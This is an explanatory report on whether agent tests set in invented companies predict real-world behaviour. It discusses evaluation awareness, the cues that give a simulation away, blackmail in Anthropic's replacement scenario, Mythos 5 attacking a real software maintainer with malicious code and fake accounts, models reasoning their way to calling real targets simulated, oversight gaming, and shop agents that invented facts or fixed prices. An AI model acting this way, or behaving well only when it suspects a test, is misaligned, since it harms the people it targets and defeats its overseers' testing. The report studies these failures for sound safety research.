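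Unwritten history is also missing, as it is from most fictional companies, because Barres and colleagues require every check to cite something in the agent's surroundings that could have taught it what to do. Experienced employees may know that a certain customer says yes on the phone and then disputes the invoice, or that the finance director formally approves purchases but always follows her deputy's advice. None of the 27 prominent benchmarks that include authority represents the second situation, where the person with the title isn't the one who really decides. A test that included such knowledge would have to give the agent weeks of experience to learn it from, or the agent would be penalized for not guessing.

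The simulated day also ends before most consequences occur. The advertiser who received an unapproved offer may hold the station to it, and the sales manager may have to give up a slot that another customer wanted. The test records the same failed check whether someone could withdraw the offer with an apology or the station loses a major account over it. A firm that knows how often its agent fails would still have to estimate how much harm each failure would do.

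## Do agents behave differently when a company looks fake?

A test of an agent's behavior predicts little if the agent would act differently outside the test. Orne found that people often try to do what they think an experiment requires. A language model that recognizes it is being tested may also adjust its behavior. This recognition, whether stated or internal, is called evaluation awareness.

A model may behave worse in a test than it would at work if it suspects that the people in its inbox are invented, because deceiving them then seems harmless, but it may behave better if it suspects that someone is checking how it behaves. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, call the belief that the surroundings are invented "simulation awareness" and measure it separately from the suspicion of being checked. A model in a hacking contest,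 for example, knows that the network is artificial but may not suspect that anyone cares whether it follows the rules.

### What gives an invented company away

Most messages in a real mailbox have nothing to do with any one problem. A tester who wants to see what an agent does with a secret has to write the emails that reveal it, but has less reason to write the parking notices and lunch invitations that would surround them. As a result, every message the agent opens may relate to the same dilemma.

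Invented companies also tend to have stock names such as "ACME", and they often have little history. For example, no employee complains about a project that failed two years ago unless the builder included that complaint.

How much a clue reveals depends on how much more common it is in tests than in real companies. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of the mailboxes an agent sees are tests, and that a bland company name appears in 30% of test mailboxes and 20% of real ones. Seeing such a name raises the probability of a test only from 50% to 60%. If 60% of test mailboxes and 5% of real ones contain a scandal about the person who is about to switch the agent off, seeing one raises the probability to 92%. A builder can easily change the company's name, but can't remove the scandal without changing what the test measures.

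### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals in invented companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The models then received information that a newer system would replace them, or that the company's plans conflicted with their goals. In the blackmail scenario, company emails also showed that the person responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair.

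Models from every developer resorted to harmful acts in at least some cases. Anthropic had deliberately removed every other way for the models to achieve their goals, and it noted that models preferred ethical ways when they had them. At the time, it knew of no models acting this harmfully in real use. The results therefore show what models may do when only harmful acts would achieve their goals, but they provide little evidence of how often an office agent would face that situation.

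The wording of the instructions mattered too. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the models' self-preservation depended on one line about their ability to continue pursuing their goals. Critics took this as a sign that the scenario had prompted the behavior. But real companies also write careless instructions, so such a result could still matter in practice.

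In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before deciding what to do. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

The natural explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. But Anthropic did not choose which runs would reach which conclusion, so something else could have influenced both the conclusion and the conduct. Suppose the model reasons carefully in 100 runs and hastily in another 100, and that its belief about the setting has no effect on what it does:

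| | Says it is a test | Says it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runs (5% blackmail) | 80 runs, 4 blackmail | 20 runs, 1 blackmails |
| Hasty runs (60% blackmail) | 10 runs, 6 blackmail | 90 runs, 54 blackmail |
| Overall rate | 11% | 50% |

These made-up figures show a large gap even though belief has no effect, because careful reasoning both raises doubts about the setting and reduces blackmail. The model's stated belief may also differ from whatever drives its behavior. To find out whether the belief matters, a researcher has to change the model's information about the setting and keep everything else the same.

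### Telling the model that the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 while testing Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations.

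In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues at the Institute took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each. Another model simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the actual internet.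 In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with 16 clarifications. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition changed its behavior much more than the facts about the maintainer did.

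Other models were similarly inconsistent. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

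These results weaken the simple reading of the blackmail figures, because they show that a model can change its answer about whether a situation is real without changing its conduct. Belief may still have affected Claude Opus 4, an older model that faced a different temptation. Mythos 5 was also well into its plan when the replay began, and the same facts might have influenced it more at the start of the task. The replay was itself a simulation, so the model may have doubted the clarifications while it worked, even though it accepted them when asked.

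### Real things that looked staged

Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated suggest that making tests more lifelike may not solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that did not support the conclusion. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers now use. Other reasons included the maintainer's openness to contributions and how few people had downloaded the software.

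The model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of fabrication in 12% of answers, although the year was 2026. In about 1%, it treated close agreement between independent sources as a sign of fabrication, although such agreement is evidence that a setting is real.

All these mistakes favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also made them more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for that cause is indirect, since they don't know exactly how the models were trained.

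If they are right, a model's description of its surroundings depends partly on its goal. A more realistic company would give such a model fewer excuses, but the model could still find some, as it did with a real person.

### When better behavior comes with more suspicion

The Institute's researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a clearly defined target, to see how common the conduct was. They recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also checked the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated and, when a model stopped short, for the main reason it gave.

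| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping | Said results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
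| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low as well, because most of its runs reached its context limit before finishing.

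Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the large drop from Mythos 5 to later Anthropic models comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. The later models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack a real person less often than the 32% rate in the test, because it usually said that the results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, which applied whether or not the surroundings were real.

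### How well models recognize tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which suggests that tests of agents in invented companies may be especially hard to disguise.

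More recent work also finds that leading models recognize tests well above chance, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows that their answers depend on which question they are asked. When asked about the motivation behind tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks, GPT-5.4 gave a probability of 5% or less that it was looking at a test. When asked about the origin of the transcripts, it gave more than 89%. A tester who used only one of these questions could conclude either that the model took the tasks for real work or that it recognized them as tests.

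A model's comments while working can also differ from its answers to later questions. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that its conduct was being tested. It may have noticed earlier without saying so, or the question may have prompted the idea. Orne met the same difficulty when he questioned his subjects after an experiment.

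Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the models do not always put into words. To look for unstated awareness, Anthropic examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and inhibited its representations of being tested. This is a better experiment than sorting runs by what the model says, because the researcher decides when to weaken the model's recognition of a test. But suppressing those representations may also disturb other things inside the model.

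OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a test will grade, reward or monitor the model. When the model acts on such reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". For example, a model that wonders aloud who will grade its report but then writes an honest one has shown verbalized metagaming, not oversight gaming. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but lists evaluation awareness as one limitation of that finding.

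Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness, low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and would otherwise misbehave at the same rate in all samples. If it suspects a test only in the 41.1% of samples where it says so, the true rate of misconduct is the observed rate divided by 0.589, or about 1.7 times as high. A firm could tolerate a correction of that size. But if the model suspects a test in 95% of samples, whether or not it says so, the true rate is 20 times the observed one. The samples that arouse suspicion may also be the ones with the strongest temptation, in which case even that correction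 would be too small.

### Making the scenario more realistic

Researchers trying to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested first look for the cause. The model may notice a flaw in the simulation, such as a file whose contents change between two readings, or it may recognize the task as the kind testers invent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues with a way to separate the two causes. The simulation software re-creates an ordinary session from real use, with no temptation in it. If a model can still tell the copy from the original, the simulation must be at fault.

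The same method would work for an invented company. A test designer could re-create an ordinary day from a real office and ask a model which version is real. If the model can't distinguish the two, but is more likely to label the company fake once a scandal is added, more realistic routine emails will not make the test more convincing.

Several groups have made the simulation more convincing. Some give the simulating software a real product's instructions and tool descriptions. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes a system called DISH, which runs the model inside the real product's software instead of an imitation. Others add a test to the end of a record of real use. With all of these methods, the tester still has to add an unusual temptation.

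Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, set their tests in a simulated AI laboratory. UK AISI regards the results as encouraging initial evidence, but warns that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model could believe the laboratory was real and still pass because the test never gave it a good enough opportunity.

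Tests on real systems are the most realistic, but the agent's mistakes there can hurt people. The Institute no longer routinely gives models internet access in its cyber tests. Cutting the connection makes a test safer, but it also gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

### Do fake settings make agents look worse or better?

Fabricated companies may make agents look worse partly because of how testers build them. Anthropic's blackmail scenario closed off the ethical options and put a scandal and a threat to the agent's existence in the same inbox, a combination few employees ever encounter. Its rates are therefore poor estimates for everyday office work. Agents' awareness that they are in a simulation is another reason to discount bad behavior, most clearly for GPT-6 Astra.

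That discount depends on models knowing when they are in a simulation, and they sometimes get this wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were online, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Such cases seem to be rare, since a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. But models also sometimes believe they are in a simulation during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. An agent that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore behave badly in a real company.

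For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model writes that the setting is simulated. Anthropic also took the incidents in its cyber tests seriously. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after those incidents.

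The case that fake settings make agents look better is stronger for the newest models, which recognize tests of conduct more often, but it is still not proven. The later Anthropic models may have improved, and their awareness of tests may have grown for unrelated reasons. A buyer can't tell from a low rate of misconduct alone whether a model has improved or is behaving better because it recognized the test, and would learn more from a test that the models rarely suspect.

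A failure in an invented company therefore deserves more weight than a clean record in one, especially if the agent often suspected a test. A firm can't use either result to predict how often the agent will fail in real work. Much of the recent evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend to other situations. To measure how far test results for office agents differ from real conduct, someone would have to compare the same agent in an invented company and a real one, under similarly strong temptations.

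## What happened when benchmark results were compared with deployment?

Researchers have rarely compared an agent's test results with its performance in real use, and the best-documented comparisons involve programming and small shops, not offices. These comparisons give good reason to expect lower success rates in real use than in tests. They provide much less evidence about whether the best agent in a test is also the best at work.

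### Why firms seldom have both numbers

Firms often know how well their agents perform at work but have no test score to compare that with. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use in 2025. Fifteen had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which a firm gives each user one of two versions at random.

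The other five teams built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The tasks are too specific to each firm for others to reuse easily.

One obstacle is the time it takes to build a benchmark. Some teams spent months collecting and labeling data because their field had no public data. Another team adapts its tools and dialogue to each client, so no single benchmark would fit them all. Real outcomes can also arrive late. An agent that prepares requests for insurance approval may seem to work well until a patient's approval is delayed.

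Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build deployed agents. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the output and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. These firms may know how often their experts accept an agent's work but not how the agent would score on any public test. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not be typical.

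### Users' ratings and seven benchmarks

Only one of these comparisons includes an invented office. It concerns OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for OpenHands, studied more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users. They assigned each new conversation at random to one of two models. After each piece of work, the software invited the user to rate the agent from one to five stars.

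One trial compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4, and a later one compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. The researchers sorted the conversations into seven task types and matched each with a benchmark. For administrative tasks they used The Agent Company, which is set in an invented software startup. The table shows how ratings and benchmark scores changed from the older model to the newer one in each trial.

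| Type of task | Ratings, Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 | Benchmark, Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 | Ratings, Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark, Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Repairing automatic builds | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing known issues | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
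| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. Their ratings of GPT-5 were 7.8% lower over all tasks. A firm that switched to GPT-5 because of its benchmark scores would have made these users less satisfied.

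The Agent Company predicted the direction of change correctly both times. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, since two random guesses would both be right one time in four. The benchmark change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 amounts to about one task out of 175. The ratings are also noisy, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the overall comparison of the two Claude models, which had 150 ratings each. Some types of task may have had as few as 35 ratings, which would roughly double that margin, so changes of 4% or 5% could easily be due to chance.

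Chen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the rating changes and the benchmark changes across the seven types of task. They report 0.66 for the first trial. For the second, they report −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text, and conclude that the relationship was weakly negative. But the seven pairs of figures in the table give correlations of 0.63 for the first trial and 0.30 for the second, so the second relationship was, if anything, positive. That result depends on one type of task, the repair of automatic builds, without which the correlation would be −0.35. With only seven pairs, even the reported 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.94.

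This correlation also only measures whether users noticed the biggest improvements on the tasks where benchmarks showed the biggest gains, while a buyer would want to know which model users preferred. If every rating change for GPT-5 had been 20 points lower, the correlation would be the same, but users would have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on six types of task instead of four.

Star ratings measure satisfaction rather than success. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who did tended to write more messages. Their ratings were only slightly higher when the agent had pushed code to a shared repository (a correlation of 0.12). In the rated sessions with GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and the agent made 16% fewer such pushes. Chen and colleagues suggest people were giving up, although fewer messages could also mean the agent needed less help.

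### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared two ways of judging the same work. The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark counts an issue as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests, but in practice a project's maintainers decide whether to accept new code.

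Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five models, covering 95 issues. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human contributions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR adjusted the models' scores by dividing the share of code that maintainers would accept by that figure, 0.68. To use made-up numbers, if a model's code passes the tests for 60 issues out of 100 and maintainers would accept it for 24, the adjustment raises the 24 to about 35 and narrows the gap from 36 points to 25. In the study itself, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Maintainers would not accept roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

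Maintainers rejected some code only because it was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and some because it broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. GPT-5's code was much worse than the Anthropic models', so a ranking based on the tests alone would favor GPT-5 more than maintainers would. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but maintainers accepted barely more of its work because many of the additional solutions were poorly written.

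The study also found that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference was no longer clear when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

This is good evidence that an automatic grader can overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. But the maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, and the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has several successors.

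Nothing in the study was fabricated, so it doesn't show what an invented company adds to the gap. It does isolate a weakness common in tests with invented companies, where a program that checks a customer record or a total can pass a report that a manager would send back. The gap could be larger or smaller for office work than for code.

### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run similar businesses in simulation and in reality. Its founders' benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives an agent a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

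A formula calculates sales in place of customers, and no customer ever writes to the agent. As a made-up example, suppose a can of soda normally costs $2, ten sell each day at that price, and sales fall by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price. If the agent raises the price by 20% to $2.40, sales fall by 30% to seven cans. The software then adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products.

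Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its results varied widely, and its worst run ended at $476.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested an agent in a real shop. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 and lost money. The agent gave away goods, handed out discount codes and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

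In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson said the results differed mainly because real customers could talk to the agent, which created situations that never came up in the simulation.

The explanation is plausible, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not among the models in the original simulation. The shop's customers worked for an AI company, and many tried to trick the agent, so an ordinary office might have been easier. Andon Labs' staff also secretly played the wholesaler, so even the real shop was partly simulated. Even without these differences, the profit from one month in one shop would be uncertain.

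Later trials suggest that the first shop's losses were not a fluke. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines run with six models. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then agreed to let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

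Since April 2026, Andon Labs has also had an agent run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 by mid-May. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

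None of these businesses can show whether the simulation ranks models correctly, because each has used only one main model at a time. In a talk titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 as the simulation's top three models. A real store run by Claude was doing badly at the time, but nobody could say whether another model would have done better there.

Andon Labs came closer to a fair ranking in a trial that began on November 30, 2026. It gave each of three models five real online businesses, each with $1,000. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would presumably have ranked higher. Even real results may not measure what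 the tester cares about, and 77 hours is a short time to judge a new business.

### How much can a few agents reveal?

Suppose someone did test nine agents in an invented company, measured all nine at a real firm, and found a correlation of 0.7. This would be a larger comparison than any of those above, and the correlation looks strong. To find its uncertainty, statisticians first convert the correlation r to a scale on which its errors follow a bell curve:

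z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For r = 0.7, z is 0.867. The standard error for n agents is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), which is about 0.408 for nine agents. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.067 to 1.667. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93.

The test could therefore be almost worthless or an excellent guide. More agents narrow the interval:

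| Agents | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot be calculated |
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

With three agents, the formula divides by zero. METR's study had five models, and the OpenHands study had three.

Random error in either measurement weakens the correlation further. Eon's comparison could reliably separate only three of its 36 pairs of models, and a firm's records of success are noisy too. If the true correlation is 0.8, and the reliability is 0.7 for the test scores and 0.6 for the workplace measure, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. A researcher who found 0.52 might attribute the weaker correlation to the company being invented, when the cause was testing too few tasks.

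### What happens between the test and the workplace

Firms usually deploy only agents that did well in tests, which weakens the measured correlation between test scores and performance in deployment. The same thing happens with employment tests when firms hire only high scorers. If scores and performance follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7 among all agents, the correlation among the top-scoring third is about 0.46. If nine agents were tested, the top third would be three agents, too few to calculate an interval like the one above.

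Petersson describes how GPT-5.5, while running the Stockholm café, defended the opening hours by pointing to the lack of sales outside them, although the café had never been open then. A firm that has used only high-scoring agents makes much the same mistake if it concludes that low-scoring ones would have failed.

Human review can hide differences between agents. In a made-up example, agent A gets 80 of 100 cases right and agent B gets 60. Reviewers check every case and correct nine out of ten errors. The firm's final results are 98% correct with A and 96% with B. A researcher who saw only these results would find almost no difference, although the reviewers corrected 18 of A's cases and 36 of B's.

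Agents with nearly the same score can need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 agent systems answered audit questions about past hospital records and stated how confident they were. The researchers then looked for the rule for sending doubtful cases to a clinician that would meet a target with the least clinician review. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The study didn't test live use, but it shows why a firm's results depend on whether the answers an agent doubts are the ones it gets wrong.

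Human review also keeps some failures out of the record of outcomes. When a customer of one of Andon Labs' machines asked for new language-processing algorithms, the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. A benchmark that lets an agent work alone for 100 steps tests different conditions, so it could make the agent look better or worse than it would with a person's help.

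The software around a model can also change its results. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, but it had also added a customer database, better web search and a display of what each item had cost. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which it considers one of the most effective changes. Over the same period, employees were growing tired of asking for discounts. Because all of this happened together, the improvement is poor evidence about any one model.

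A randomized trial avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. In the OpenHands trials, changing the model altered ratings by 6% to 8%, while showing users the agent's plan raised them by about 3%. This suggests that the model mattered more than that feature, but not that software matters little in general. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a firm's existing workflow, so some teams keep an old one running. Such a firm could get worse results from the model with the higher benchmark score.

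Conditions in a real deployment also change over time. The Stockholm café ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro while newspapers were covering its opening, then switched to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 seemed to do better, but the two models faced different customers.

### Which of the four predictions have been tested?

Researchers have tested success rates most directly, but only for code. METR's 24-point gap shows that a benchmark can greatly overstate how much of a model's work people would accept. None of these studies compares an agent's success rate in an invented office with its success rate on the same kinds of task in a real one.

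Researchers have barely tested whether models rank the same way in fabricated companies as in real ones. The OpenHands trials compared only two pairs of models, so the invented startup's agreement with users could be luck. The earlier study of call centers found similar rankings in simulated and real organizations, but its models made forecasts and did not carry out office tasks.

The vending businesses allow an informal comparison of kinds of failure:

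| Kind of failure | In the simulation | In real shops |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about events | Tried to stock goods that had not arrived | Invented a conversation with a supplier's employee |
| Panic | Tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee | Called a delay in refunds a "nuclear" crisis |
| Idleness | Stopped ordering stock for long periods | Not prominent in the reports |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible | Discounts, free goods and sales below cost |

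The simulation gave useful warning that agents could form false beliefs and panic, but it could not reveal their eagerness to please customers, which was probably the main reason the real shops didn't make money. Builders can add a difficulty to a simulation once real use has exposed it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that draws on lessons from real deployments and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

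The cause of a failure may be harder to predict from a simulation than the failure itself. Andon Labs' staff suspected that the café's agent bought too much because its earlier orders no longer fit within the limited amount of text it could read. In the simulation, Backlund and Petersson had found no clear link between breakdowns and when the agent reached that limit. The café's problem may have been different from those in the simulation, or the staff may have been wrong about the cause.

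Nobody in these comparisons measured how often the same agent committed harmful acts in tests and in deployment, but the kinds of misconduct seem to differ. In simulations with competing vending machines, agents colluded to fix prices, and one lied to a supplier about a rival's offer. When agents ran real machines, Andon Labs found that nearly all deception involved making something up to please a customer. GPT-5, for instance, described in detail a purchasing tool it didn't have. The simulations and the real machines used different models, and the incentives also differed, since the simulated agents were competing with rivals while the real ones were talking to customers.

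Real use rarely provides enough repetitions to estimate how common a harmful act is. When Gemini ran a real radio station for Andon Labs, it agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. To measure how often this would happen, the company copied the station's history up to that point. It then repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though 25 refusals by each model are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

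## Can real company data be used instead?

Andon Labs' radio test started from the record of a real station, and each model took over from there. Testers can also buy or download a company's archive, turn past work into tasks, or run an agent alongside the staff who do the job now. Each method removes some of the doubt about invented data, but testers usually lose one of the advantages of invented data, such as a reliable answer key or the freedom to let the agent act.

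### Enron's emails

The best-known archive of real company data is a collection of Enron's emails. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published them in 2003, while investigating whether energy traders had manipulated markets in the western states. The version most researchers use has about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers.

Enron employees wrote these emails in the course of their work, so they contain the curt replies and digressions that generated mailboxes tend to lack. This makes them useful for checking whether fabricated emails look realistic, but they are less useful for testing an agent. Most date from around 2000, before workplace chat and shared online documents were common, and they come from an energy trader on its way to bankruptcy. The collection doesn't include the company's databases, and the usual research version also leaves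 out attachments. If a tester asks whether a customer paid for a contract, the agent has nowhere to look up the payment, and the tester has no record to grade the answer against.

Enron's employees never agreed to have their emails published, and many of the messages are personal. The archive's distributors later deleted some at employees' request, but they can't remove copies that people had already downloaded. Models have probably been trained on the emails, since they are part of the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text. An agent might therefore answer a question about an Enron deal from memory. Singh and colleagues' imitation of Enron's mail avoids the privacy problem, but it is again synthetic data.

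### The records of failed startups

Newer archives are now for sale. Gizmodo reports that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has opened a marketplace where those startups can license their source code, documents, Slack messages and emails. The firm handled nearly 100 deals in a year, typically for $10,000 to $100,000, according to *Shuttered Startups Are Selling Slack and Email Archives to Train AI*, a Particle.news summary of a Forbes article. One former chief executive sold her company's complete chat, email and task-tracking archives for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

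Such archives are recent and can include records of the same events from several systems, so they avoid two of Enron's weaknesses. But AI laboratories buy them mainly for training, often to build simulated workplaces where agents practice. Once a developer has trained a model on an archive, a good score on a test built from it may reflect that training. A tester could pay for exclusive use, but the records would still come from a startup that closed, and they may differ greatly from those of a large, profitable insurer.

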